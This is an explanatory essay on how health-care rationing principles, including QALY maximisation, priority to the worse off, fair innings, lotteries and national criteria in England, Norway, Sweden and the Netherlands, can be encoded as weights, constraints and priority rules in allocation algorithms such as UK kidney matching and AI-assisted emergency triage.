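# Encoding health priority-setting principles into automated allocation objectives

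## How health care is rationed, and what an allocation objective does

Priority setting in health care means deciding which patients or treatments come first when resources cannot cover them all. Health economists have largely dropped the older term, "rationing", with its connotations of wartime shortage, though *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* treats the two as broadly the same thing. Rich countries ration as well as poor ones, because a health service with a fixed budget and no waste left to cut can pay for something new only by giving up something it already does. For some resources, such as donor livers, more money cannot immediately increase the supply.

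Software now helps make some of these decisions, and it needs more precise rules than people do. A committee can agree to "give priority to the severely ill" and then argue, case by case, over who counts as severely ill and how much priority they should get. A program that ranks patients needs a number for severity and another for how much weight severity gets relative to everything else. Its designers put these numbers into an objective function, the quantity the program maximizes.

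### Three levels of decision

Researchers usually sort priority setting by who does it. The review *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* uses the standard labels of macro for national decisions, meso for those of a region or hospital, and micro for those of frontline clinicians. Decisions at higher levels often limit those at lower levels, as *Rationing is a reality in rural physiotherapy* notes. For automation, it is more useful to sort by the decision being made: which treatments a system funds at all, in what order people on a list are treated, or who gets an available bed today.

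The two ways of sorting overlap but don't match exactly. For instance, a national rule orders the UK's kidney waiting list, and in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, Segal classes transplant priority as "macroallocation", along with vaccine policy and research funding. The people who write such rules make decisions about statistical lives, while a doctor with one free intensive care bed makes decisions about identified ones.

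In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out health technology assessment (HTA), the official appraisal of whether a treatment is worth funding. Independent committees weigh the evidence, and their recommendation normally obliges the National Health Service (NHS) to pay for the treatment within three months (NICE, 2022). NICE reports that the committees recommend 91% of treatments, around 70 a year. In Norway, parliament approved three criteria (health benefit, resources and severity), which two national systems apply, one for specialist care and one for reimbursed prescriptions, according to the Norwegian government. People make these funding decisions, but they make considerable use of computers to model what a treatment costs and how long patients live on it.

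Health care is rationed partly by the order in which patients are treated. England's waiting list stood at 7.33 million in July 2026, according to COVER, with 65.3% of patients seen within the 18-week target. Organs are scarcer. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation, reports in *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) that 8,280 people were on the UK's active transplant list at the end of the 2025/26 financial year, and that 4,602 transplants took place during that year. NHSBT's specialist advisory groups draft the allocation rules, and a clinical governance group approves them on behalf of its board.

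Under NHSBT's *Kidney Transplantation* (2024), a computer algorithm ranks the eligible patients for almost every kidney from a deceased donor. The left kidney is offered to the first patient on the list and the right one to the second, though transplant centres can decline an offer. For the highest-risk donors aged 70 and over, the centre with the top-ranked patient is offered both kidneys and may give them to anyone on its own list.

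Clinicians decide who gets the bed today, often within minutes, and software has begun to advise them. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool in three US emergency departments over about 170,000 visits. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint and medical problems to predict three outcomes: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery within 12 hours, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two is likely enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, which puts the patient at the front of the queue. It assigns everyone else to levels 3 to 5 by their probability of hospital admission. The triage nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and may overrule it.

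After the tool arrived, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. Levin and colleagues used a before-and-after comparison to attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Levin, who works for the diagnostics company Danaher, and his colleagues mainly studied the financial effect and left patients' health out of the calculation. The hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million under one accounting method and $0.9 million under another. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting a similar system in mid-2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention to use AI-augmented triage systems*. England plans to sort patients this way before they leave home. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*,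 that AI in the NHS App will direct people to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and should reach 200,000 people in its first year. Health leaders have questioned the evidence for it.

Segal argues for software at the bedside using the example of two patients who both need the CT scanner, one with a suspected stroke and one with a suspected brain bleed. Everyone agrees that the most urgent patient should go first, but the rule doesn't settle which patient that is. The answer depends on which doctor is judging and how hard each doctor pushes for their own patient. Segal's case is that an algorithm would at least treat like cases alike. That seems right, but a consistent program also repeats its mistakes, and somebody still has to choose what "urgent" means. In the American tool, whoever set the probability cut-offs made part of that choice.

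### Health gained and health given up

Health economists usually compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug using a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of an imaginary patient, Helen, who has three years to live at 0.61 of full health, or 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 QALYs. With a new treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs. The treatment gains her 3.02 QALYs because she would live longer and in better health.

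The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it gives over current care. If Helen's treatment cost £60,400 more than her current care, its ICER would be £60,400 ÷ 3.02 = £20,000 per QALY. A health system can then compare the ICER with a threshold, the most it will normally pay per QALY. England's threshold is a range, which the government raised to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY in April 2026. Of 19 high-income countries in a review that POST cites, 15 use QALYs in their decisions, but only three have a formal threshold.

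The reason for having a threshold at all is opportunity cost, the health that other patients lose because the money (or the organ, or the bed) went here. Suppose the NHS can buy one QALY elsewhere for £25,000. Then every £25,000 it spends on a new drug costs some other patient, whom nobody in the room can name, about one QALY. Net health benefit puts the gain and the loss into one number:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

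NICE defines it the same way in its glossary, but calls the threshold the "maximum acceptable incremental cost-effectiveness ratio". NICE takes a positive value to mean that the health of the whole population improves, and a negative value to mean that it gets worse because the care other people lose would have done more good.

For a treatment that adds health at extra cost, checking whether the ICER is below the threshold is the same test as checking whether the net health benefit is positive. If Q is the QALYs gained, C the extra cost and k the threshold, then the ICER is C ÷ Q and the net health benefit is Q − C ÷ k. When C ÷ Q is below k, C ÷ k is below Q, so the net health benefit is above zero. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* describes the two as mathematically equivalent.

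A computer can sum net health benefits across patients, but not incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs). An ICER also doesn't show whether a treatment increases both cost and health or reduces both. For example, one treatment might cost £30,000 more and gain 1 QALY, while another saves £30,000 and loses 1 QALY. Both have an ICER of £30,000, so an optimiser that minimised ICERs would rank them equally. At a threshold of £25,000, the first has a net health benefit of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 QALYs and the second has −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 QALYs.

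The subtraction gives the true loss to other patients only if the threshold, k, matches what the health service actually gets for its money at the margin. A threshold that ministers set as policy may not. NICE concedes that it lacks complete information on the costs and QALYs of everything the NHS might displace, which is one reason its committees work with a range and have no automatic cut-off.

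### The forms a principle can take

The aim of helping the patients who should come first can be turned into quite different formulas. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) assumes that a single number can describe how well off each person is. "Greatest need" then means choosing the people with the lowest number before they receive anything, "best outcome" those with the highest number afterwards, and "greatest gain" those with the largest increase. The American triage tool is closest to "greatest need", since it ranks people by how likely they are to do badly. To rank them by gain, it would have to predict how each person would do with and without prompt care.

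Having settled on a formula, a designer has to decide how it enters the system. The simplest way is as a reward term, one component of the objective function. The system multiplies each term by a weight and adds them up:

score = (weight 1 × term 1) + (weight 2 × term 2) + …

A weight sets how much of one good thing makes up for a shortage of another, whether or not anyone meant it to.

The UK kidney rule shows this clearly because it includes waiting time. NHSBT places most patients on the list in Tier B, where it ranks them by a score with eight elements. Each day of waiting adds 1 point. The score subtracts half the square of the age difference between donor and patient, so a 20-year-old loses 800 points on a kidney from a 60-year-old, equivalent to 800 days of waiting. If the donor died after brain death, a patient in the donor's region gains 500 points, equivalent to about sixteen months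 of waiting.

Unlike a weight, a constraint is a condition that the system must meet, however much this worsens the objective. A patient whose blood group is incompatible with the donor's is not eligible for the kidney, however high the patient's score. NHSBT also does not consider anyone who joined the list before turning 18 for a kidney from a donor over 60. The program enforces both conditions in the same way, although the first is biological and the second is partly a judgement about what children should receive. Constraints can also be impossible to meet, which weights cannot. A rule that every patient in some group must get a bed has no solution on a night with fewer beds than such patients, so the designer has to specify in advance what happens then.

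A strict priority rule puts everyone in one group ahead of everyone in another and uses the score only to rank patients within each group. In the kidney scheme, Tier A contains the patients who are hardest to match and anyone who has waited seven years, and they all come before Tier B patients regardless of points. Waiting time is therefore a term in the score that other terms can outweigh for the first seven years, and after that it guarantees priority over Tier B.

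Designers can also change the form a principle takes. NHSBT's *Kidney Offering Scheme* lists which patients belonged to each of the five tiers that the previous scheme, from 2006, used for kidneys from donors after brain death. Children with no tissue mismatch to the donor came before every adult. Under the current rule, youth and a good tissue match mostly earn points instead. On the term that combines them, a perfectly matched ten-year-old gets about 3,320 points and a perfectly matched 56-year-old about 1,100. The difference equals the points for roughly six years of waiting, so an adult who has waited long enough can now go ahead of a child.

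The last form is a lottery, which gives each eligible person a chance of being chosen instead of a place in a ranking. The chances can be equal, or the designer can give some people better odds. Das counts lotteries, along with queues and quotas, among the methods that institutions have long used. A program that maximises a score will not hold a lottery unless someone writes one into it. Without one, if two patients differ by a thousandth of a point, the program will always choose the one with the higher score, even when nobody believes that the measurements are that precise.

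### A running example

This example uses three invented treatments, A, B and C, and all their numbers are invented too. Each is for a different group of patients and costs £30,000 more per patient than current care. At £25,000 per QALY, that money would buy 30,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1.2 QALYs for other people.

| Treatment | QALYs gained | ICER | QALYs displaced | Net health benefit | QALYs patients expect under current care | QALYs healthy people of the same age and sex expect |
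|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | £20,000 | 1.2 | +0.3 | 17 | 20 |
| B | 1.0 | £30,000 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| C | 1.2 | £25,000 | 1.2 | 0 | 5.5 | 18 |

An objective that counts only net health benefit ranks A first, C second and B last. It funds A. C gains exactly as much health as it displaces, so a designer would need a tie-break to decide whether to fund it. The objective does not fund B, because treating 100 patients with B would cost £3 million and gain them 100 QALYs, while the same money would gain 120 QALYs elsewhere.

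NICE also asks for net health benefit at £35,000 per QALY. At that threshold, the displaced health falls to about 0.86 QALYs and all three treatments have a positive net benefit, roughly +0.64 for A, +0.34 for C and +0.14 for B. Changing only the threshold changes which treatments a system would fund, but not their ranking, because all three cost the same.

The last two columns of the table show that B's patients can expect the equivalent of less than five months of full health, while healthy people of their age and sex can expect ten years. A's patients can expect the equivalent of 17 years of full health. The objective counts a QALY the same for both groups because its single term does not depend on how ill a patient was to begin with.

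## The principles and the arguments for them

Whether treatment B's patients deserve extra weight for being so ill is a moral question that data about them can't settle. The objective in the example selects A because it follows a single principle, maximising total health. Other principles would favour B, require a lottery, or make the choice depend first on the patients' ages.

### Maximising total health

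Utilitarians hold that a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is worth the same whoever gets it, so a health service should produce as many QALYs as it can. On this view, patients nobody can identify count as much as those we can. Anyone who would fund a treatment that produces fewer QALYs than the alternative has to explain why the larger losses of unidentified patients should count for less.

*Competing principles for allocating health care resources* (Carter, Gordon and Watt, 2016) uses an invented case to compare maximising health with equalising it. Two patients start at a health level of zero and must share six identical treatments. One responds well and the other poorly, and each further treatment helps a patient less than the one before. If the poor responder gets all six, that patient reaches 23 units of health. Moving one treatment to the good responder raises that patient from 0 to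 33 and lowers the poor responder by one unit. Total health is highest when the good responder gets between three and four treatments, because moving any more would take more health from the poor responder than it gave the good one. Making the two equally healthy would mean giving the good responder less than one treatment. Their combined health would then be at most 46 units, compared with 55 if the good responder got one treatment and the poor responder five.

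An allocation system that maximises total health gain gives two equally ill people unequal care if one responds better to treatment. Carter and colleagues add that such a system needs to know how severe people's illnesses are only to calculate how much they will gain. If healthier people will gain more, they get the care.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, object that equal treatment is owed to people rather than to QALYs. They also object that QALYs give less weight to extra years lived with a disability. The British measure they cite rates life with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of perfect health, so ten more years count as 8.5 QALYs for someone with that impairment and 10 for someone without it. Yet a person who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year just as much.

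McMillan and Hope defended the QALY in a commentary printed next to Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel's *Standing By Our Principles* (2010). They argued that QALYs look worst when they are the only factor in choosing whose life to save. Much of what a health service buys doesn't affect survival, and in those cases quality of life is the main thing to compare. This is a good defence of the QALY as a measure, but it gives less support to the rule of maximising total QALYs.

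### Whether the numbers should count

Maximising also assumes that benefits to different people can be added together. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied this. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, so that all six have an even chance, and would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

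Taurek's argument starts from a version of the case in which the drug belongs to the one person, David. Most people think David may keep it. If the five told him that it would be worse for them to die than for him to die, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of them stands to lose one life, as David does, and nobody stands to lose five. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

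Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered both points. David may favour himself because the life is his own, but a bystander who loses nothing either way has no such permission. The claim about headaches is only that fifty of them might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are one. A person could sensibly judge that fifty of their own headaches would be worse than one migraine, and Parfit saw no reason why "sum of suffering" should mean something different when the headaches are spread across fifty people.

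Parfit has the stronger argument in this exchange, and few people would really toss a coin to decide between saving fifty people and saving one. But someone can think that five lives outweigh one and still deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a life. Parfit suspected that people who say this are mostly moved by sympathy for whoever would be worst off. To test this, he asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The person with arthritis faces the bigger harm, but without help everyone would end up equally badly off, with both conditions. Anyone who would help the larger group in this case does not object to adding up small harms as such.

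An objective function can't stay neutral here. Suppose saving a life is worth 40 QALYs and a cream for a mild rash is worth 0.01, or less than four days of full health. A program that adds up QALYs will prefer the cream once there are more than 4,000 people with the rash. Giving the dying patient a weight of 3 raises the number to 12,000. If L is the large benefit, b the small one and w the weight on the large one, the small benefits win as soon as the number of people who get them exceeds

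(w × L) ÷ b

A weighted sum implements the disputed view that many small benefits can outweigh one life. However large the designer makes w, a large enough number of small benefits will outweigh that life, and w determines only how many are needed.

A designer who disagrees needs a different form, such as a strict priority rule that deals with every life-saving case before any other, or a floor below which a benefit counts as zero. The floor fits the view of Persad and colleagues that a few weeks of life may be insignificant next to a large benefit. Its drawback is that a very small difference in the size of a benefit can determine whether it counts in full or not at all.

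Many people hold a view between these extremes, which is harder to program than either. Suppose enough lost legs outweigh one death, and enough broken wrists outweigh those lost legs, but a death outweighs any number of broken wrists. No score can reproduce this circular ranking, because if the wrists score higher than the legs and the legs score higher than the death, the wrists must also score higher than the death.

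### Equal chances

Some people who think that numbers count still defend tossing a coin. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway because the extra good outweighs the unfairness. For Broome, fairness depends on how people's claims are met relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness can be perfect even if the candidates get "very little, or indeed none at all". On that account, throwing a donor kidney away would be perfectly fair to everyone waiting for it, so fairness can't be the only principle. Where claims differ in strength, Broome favours a lottery that gives stronger claims better odds, though critics reply that nobody could work out those odds.

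How much weight fairness should get depends on how many more people could be saved by setting it aside. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, imagines a choice between saving a group of 1,000,000 people and saving another of 1,000,001. The extra life matters, but Lawlor thinks giving two million people an equal chance of being saved may matter more.

Persad and colleagues note that lotteries are also quick, require little information about patients, are hard to corrupt, and prevent tiny differences from deciding who lives. But lotteries ignore large differences too. Drawing lots between someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain four months seems wrong to almost everybody. The usual answer is to use lotteries only among candidates who are roughly equal, which requires someone to define "roughly equal".

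Persad and colleagues reject the common view that a queue is a kind of natural lottery, because queues favour people who hear about a treatment early, travel easily and don't have to arrange child care. In the United States, well-off transplant patients have put themselves on several waiting lists at once.

### Priority to the worse off

*Equality or priority* (Parfit, 1991) separates two aims that someone who cares about the badly off may have. They may want people to be equal, or may want help to go first to those who have least. If equality is good in itself, then making every healthy person as ill as the sickest would be an improvement in one respect, though it would help nobody. Most people find this implication absurd, and philosophers call the argument based on it the levelling-down objection. Parfit's alternative, now known as prioritarianism, is that a benefit matters more the worse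 off its recipient is. It avoids the objection because on this view there is nothing good about taking health away from anyone.

A prioritarian can represent priority for the worse off as a curve of moral value that flattens as health rises. If the moral value of a person's health is its square root, someone who goes from 4 units of health to 9 moves from a value of 2 to 3, a gain of 1. Someone who goes from 16 to 24 moves from 4 to about 4.9, a gain of about 0.9. The smaller health improvement counts for more because it went to the person with less health. The square root is one choice among many, and the argument for priority doesn't determine how steep the curve should be. These values are still added across people, so enough small gains to healthy people will outweigh a large gain to a sick one.

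In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He didn't propose this as a rule for hospitals, where it would be disastrous because it would devote all resources to tiny improvements for the patient in the worst condition. According to Persad and colleagues, Rawls thought strict orderings suited the basic structure of rights and incomes, not the distribution of particular resources. Parfit also notes that Rawls would not have applied the principle to individuals. A designer who cites Rawls to justify putting the sickest patient first is therefore using his principle in a way he didn't intend.

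Daniels extended Rawls's theory to health, arguing that illness narrows the range of lives a person could reasonably choose, so health care protects fair equality of opportunity. This explains well why a society might share out health care more equally than holidays or cars. It is less useful for ranking patients, since nearly everyone on a waiting list is losing opportunities of some kind. Daniels acknowledged this limit. Carter and colleagues quote him on "unsolved rationing problems", where reasonable people continue to disagree and where he thought it was easier to agree on a fair process than on principles.

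People also disagree about when to measure how badly off someone is. Emergency departments treat the sickest first, and the rules for allocating livers and hearts also give the sickest priority. Persad and colleagues think this is a mistake whenever the shortage is permanent. If a liver goes to the patient who is sickest today, someone with slowly progressing disease may later die for lack of a second liver, perhaps at a younger age than the recipient and after a harder life.

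Kerstein and Bognar found it invidious to refuse to treat a person in pain because their life has gone well overall. Persad and colleagues replied in *Standing By Our Principles* that dentists make the same trade when they cause pain now to prevent more of it later. The comparison is weak, since the dentist's patient gets the benefit and the refused patient doesn't. Their better reply was that they were writing about treatments that extend life, not pain relief.

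### Need

Politicians and clinicians often say that care should go to those in greatest need. Everyone can agree to this because "need" has several meanings. Carter and colleagues distinguish need as poor initial health from need as the resources required to give a person all the benefit they can get. Need could also mean a person's capacity to benefit.

These definitions of need rank the patients for the three treatments in the running example differently. If need means poor health at the outset, B's patients come first, since they can expect only 0.4 QALYs under current care, and A's patients come last with 17. If it means capacity to benefit, A's patients come first with 1.5 QALYs and B's come last with 1.0. If it means the resources required, and one course of treatment achieves all the possible benefit, the three groups tie at £30,000.

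Ranking only by initial health also sends care to people it can't help, and ranking only by the resources required favours conditions because they take more resources to treat. Only two of the eight principles that Carter and colleagues compare consider both how ill people are and how much each unit of resources would help them. One aims to bring patients as close as possible to the same final health, and the other aims to restore them equally towards the population norm.

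### A fair innings

The economist Alan Williams argued in the 1990s that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of life in reasonable health, and that people who have had one have a weaker claim than those who may never get it. Carter and colleagues explain that this principle is based on the health a person accumulates over a lifetime, whereas a severity measure is based on a patient's current state or prospects.

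Healthy people of the same age and sex as B's patients can expect only 10 more QALYs, compared with 20 for A's, so B's patients are probably much older. A rule that favours the severely ill would move them up the list and a fair-innings rule would move them down, although both rules put the worst off first.

An obvious objection to favouring younger people is that it is ageist. Persad and colleagues answer that age is unlike race or sex because everybody passes through every age, so a rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds favours each of us at some point. They also borrow an argument from Daniels that a prudent person who had to spread a fixed amount of life-saving care over their own life would put more of it in the early years, to improve their chance of reaching old age. Both arguments assume that the rule is in force throughout a person's life. People who are already 65 when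 a government adopts it had no priority at 25 and now have lower priority than younger people.

### Usefulness and past service

During a flu pandemic, vaccinating the workers who make the vaccine saves other people's lives. Putting them first for this reason is called priority for instrumental value, and it doesn't assume that the workers matter more in themselves. Persad and colleagues accept it where a particular person is indispensable to a health goal.

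History explains the caution about allocating by social usefulness. In the 1940s an American committee gave penicillin to soldiers before civilians, partly because of how quickly they could return to duty. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle rationed dialysis partly by social worth and favoured parents and churchgoers. One critic wrote that the region was no place for a Thoreau with kidney failure. Judgments of usefulness easily become judgments of conventionality, and making them can require demeaning inquiries into people's lives.

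Reciprocity rewards people for what they have already done or risked. Past organ donors are the clearest example, since they made a serious sacrifice and there is no surplus of donors. Persad and colleagues think the case is weaker for laboratory staff who make vaccines, because they run little risk and could be replaced. Rewarding healthy habits would require investigating how each patient had lived.

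### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues sorted eight principles into four groups. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it includes something that doesn't. An insufficient principle can still be useful in combination with others, but any system that includes a flawed one is also flawed.

| Group | Principle | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
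| Treating people equally | Lottery | Include |
| Treating people equally | First come, first served | Exclude |
| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first | Exclude |
| Favouring the worst off | Youngest first | Include |
| Maximising total benefits | Most lives saved | Include |
| Maximising total benefits | Prognosis, or most life-years saved | Include |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value | Include only in some public health emergencies |
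| Social usefulness | Reciprocity | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel propose the complete lives system, which combines youngest first, prognosis, most lives saved and lottery, and adds instrumental value in emergencies. They designed it for life-saving resources that are always scarce, such as hearts for transplant, and thought it was too early to apply it to health care as a whole.

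The best-known feature of the complete lives system is a curve that relates age to the chance of getting treatment. The chance is highest between roughly 15 and 40 and lower for infants and the old. Persad and colleagues think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a two-month-old, because the young adult has plans that only a longer life can fulfil and has received years of education and care that an early death would waste. The system therefore departs from a pure youngest-first rule, which would favour babies. The curve shows probabilities, so taken literally it describes a weighted lottery, not a ranking.

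Kerstein and Bognar argued that this discriminates unfairly against children. They also objected that a system based on investment should favour diplomats and business leaders, on whom society has spent even more. Persad and colleagues replied that they count only the investment everyone is entitled to by a given age, so a poor teenager ranks equally with a rich one and the effect levels off after adolescence. Kerstein and Bognar were also willing to put adolescents before infants, but on the ground that infants are not yet persons. Persad and colleagues observed that the public would find this reason much harder to accept.

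The critics' other complaint, that the system gives too little guidance, was better founded. They asked whether to save one 20-year-old for four years or two 55-year-olds for two years each. Persad and colleagues leaned towards the 20-year-old but accepted that several answers were permissible and that a lottery might be best. They had already described their system as "not an algorithm, but a framework". However, they ruled out giving one principle five or ten times the weight of another, because that would in effect leave only one.

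Kerstein and Bognar proposed an algorithm for balancing lives saved against life-years. It calculates how strongly each principle favours one side, as a ratio, and follows the larger ratio. Persad and colleagues tested it on a choice between saving two people for 30 years each and saving 80 people for a week each. The two would gain 60 life-years and the 80 about 1.6, a ratio of 37.5 to 1 in favour of the two. On lives saved, the ratio is 80 to 2, or 40 to 1, in favour of the 80. The algorithm therefore lets two people die to give 80 others a week each. Persad and colleagues concluded that any appealing algorithm will have surprising implications, which is a good reason to test an algorithm on such cases before using it.

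### What countries have adopted

Governments have had to choose principles while philosophers still disagree about them. Norway has revised its criteria several times. *A new proposal for priority setting in Norway* recommended setting priorities by benefit, resources and the health a person would lose over a whole lifetime, which is close to the fair innings principle. Parliament then endorsed a white paper from its 2015–16 session that replaced lifetime health loss with severity, and specialist care used that version. The health ministry's 2021 white paper, *Nytte, ressurs og alvorlighet* ("Benefit, resources and severity"), extended the same three criteria to municipal health care and publicly funded dental care, with some changes in wording. Under that wording, a treatment gets higher priority the greater its expected benefit, the more severe the condition and the fewer resources it requires.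 Severity covers the risk of death, loss of function and pain, and takes into account the patient's present state, how long it will last and the future years of life at stake. The wording doesn't specify how much of one criterion makes up for a lack of another.

A 2025 white paper, *Helse for alle* ("Health for all"), kept the three criteria and proposed that appraisals should show separately how much staff time a treatment takes. It left out public health measures, for which a committee recommended four criteria in Regjeringen's *NOU 2025* (2025). In its May 2025 response, Stortinget's *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, the parliamentary health committee argued mostly about what should count as a benefit or a cost. The Conservatives and the Progress Party wanted a secondary analysis that included effects on work and the welfare system where relevant. A majority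 feared that this would give lower priority to people who will never be able to work, which continued an old dispute over social usefulness.

A different majority criticised the figure for opportunity cost, which came from an English model and had not been adjusted for rising prices in ten years. Centre Party members pointed out that the Directorate of Health had used 588,000 kroner per QALY in 2012, while later official committees used 275,000. The health committee recommended a new estimate from Norwegian data and, by the end of 2025, a quick adjustment for prices and productivity. Labour members warned that a higher figure would mean less health for each krone if it was not based on what the health service can achieve. Norway's parties largely agree on the principles, but the choice of opportunity cost figure could double the price the country will pay for a given health gain.

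Sweden's parliament adopted three principles in 1997 and ranked them. Under the first, human dignity, everyone has equal value whatever their personal characteristics or role in society. This excludes some reasons for choosing between patients but doesn't rank them. The second, need and solidarity, directs more resources to those with the greatest needs. The third is cost-effectiveness, which the government originally meant for comparing treatments for the same condition. If a program applied this order strictly and measured need on a fine scale, cost-effectiveness would almost never affect its decisions, because it would matter only when two patients had equal need. In practice, the Swedish agency that decides which medicines to subsidise accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe conditions, so it weighs need against cost-effectiveness instead of applying the ranking strictly.

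In 1991 a Dutch government committee chaired by the cardiologist Dunning proposed that the basic insurance package should cover only care that is necessary, effective and efficient, and that people can't reasonably pay for themselves. Care that failed any one test was excluded, however well it did on the others, so each test worked as a constraint. The Dutch National Health Care Institute now assesses necessity, effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and feasibility. In its cost-effectiveness test, it accepts a higher cost per QALY where a disease takes a larger share of patients' remaining health.

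## Writing health benefit as a term

Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands all include benefit or effectiveness in their criteria, and economists have done more to quantify benefit than to quantify any other principle. Benefit measured in QALYs is already in a form that a program can add up. But estimating QALYs takes several steps, each involving moral choices, and a designer who uses an estimate in an objective function adopts those choices too.

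### From a questionnaire to a QALY

NICE prefers to measure quality of life with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire in which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers to each question. A patient's answers form a five-digit profile, with one digit per question and 3,125 possible profiles. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst state the questionnaire can describe.

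A scoring table called a value set converts each profile into one number, its utility, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. It starts from 1 and makes a deduction for each problem, with bigger deductions for worse problems:

utility = 1 − (sum of the deductions for the five answers)

The sizes of the deductions come from the public. For the new British value set, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026) interviewed 1,200 adults using a method called time trade-off. The interviewer describes a state of poor health and asks whether the person would rather live in it for a given time or in full health for a shorter time. The interviewer then varies the shorter time until the person finds the two options equally good. If ten years in the poor state seem as good as seven in full health, its utility for that person is 0.7. The interviews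 covered 102 health states, and a statistical model estimated the utilities of the rest.

Some states score below 0 because people judged them worse than being dead. The lowest value in the new set is −0.567. A program that maximised QALYs would count each extra year in that state as a loss and an earlier death as an improvement. Raising all negative values to 0 would prevent this, but the program would then count no benefit from a treatment that improved someone's health state from −0.5 to 0.

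The remaining steps are arithmetic. Analysts multiply utility by time, discount the later years, and subtract what patients could expect under current care:

QALYs gained = sum over all years t of (utility with the treatment − utility under current care) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, and a patient who has died has a utility of 0. NICE normally uses a rate of 3.5%, so a QALY ten years from now counts as 0.71 and one thirty years from now as 0.36. It can use 1.5% for some treatments that restore people to health for a very long time, and at that rate a QALY thirty years from now counts as 0.64.

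Helen, the imaginary patient whose treatment takes her from three years at a quality weight of 0.61 to five years at 0.97, gains 3.02 QALYs before discounting. If the first year counts in full and the annual discount rate r is 3.5%, she gains about 2.76. Her treatment costs an extra £60,400, so if the NHS pays all of that at the start, discounting raises the ICER from £20,000 to about £21,850 per QALY.

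### Which inputs are facts

Net health benefit is the QALYs gained, minus the extra cost divided by the threshold. More data can correct some inputs to this formula, but others depend on value judgments.

| Input | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Survival with and without the treatment | Fact, estimated from trials and models and often uncertain |
| Patients' answers to the questionnaire | Fact about what patients report |
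| Utility of each health state | Value judgement by the people surveyed, and by whoever decided to ask them |
| Discount rate | Mostly a judgement about how much later health should count |
| Whose health to include | Value judgement |
| Extra cost | Fact, once someone has decided which budgets count |
| Threshold | Fact if it measures displaced health, policy choice if ministers set it |

The choice of whose health to include is easy to overlook. A new drug can also affect the quality of life of a patient's carer, and NICE allows appraisals to include this. But a review that NICE cites found that only 4% of the technology appraisals published up to 2022 did so. A program that takes its QALYs from those appraisals will nearly always give carers a weight of zero, though nobody may have decided that it should.

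### A new value set

Until this year, NICE valued health states using the older EQ-5D-3L, which offers three answers to each question, and data that NICE dates to the early 1990s. In spring 2026 it consulted on switching to the values estimated by Rowen and colleagues. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new values to see what would change.

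The cancer medicines all became more cost-effective, and their ICERs fell by a median of 12%. The non-cancer medicines that didn't extend life all became less cost-effective, and their ICERs rose by a median of 59%. This group included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea and psoriasis. For non-cancer medicines that extended life, ICERs fell in seven of 11 cases.

This happens because the new set gives most states a higher utility and raises the worst ones most. Suppose it moves a poor state from 0.5 to 0.6 and a better one from 0.8 to 0.82 (these numbers are invented). A drug that extends life by two years in the poor state now gains 1.2 QALYs instead of 1, because each year in that state has a higher value. A drug that improves someone's health from the poor state to the better one for ten years gains 2.2 QALYs instead of 3, because the two states are closer together.

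For the medicines that improved only quality of life, the QALYs gained fell by a median of 37%. Dividing the same cost by 63% of the QALYs multiplies the ICER by about 1.59. A medicine that cost £20,000 per QALY under the old values would cost nearly £32,000 under the new ones.

Biz and colleagues report that the old set also deducted 0.269, on top of the ordinary deductions, from any profile with at least one "extreme" problem. A treatment that relieved a patient's only extreme problem therefore earned a large bonus, while one that eased several moderate problems did not. An optimiser using those values would tend to favour patients whose only extreme problem could be relieved.

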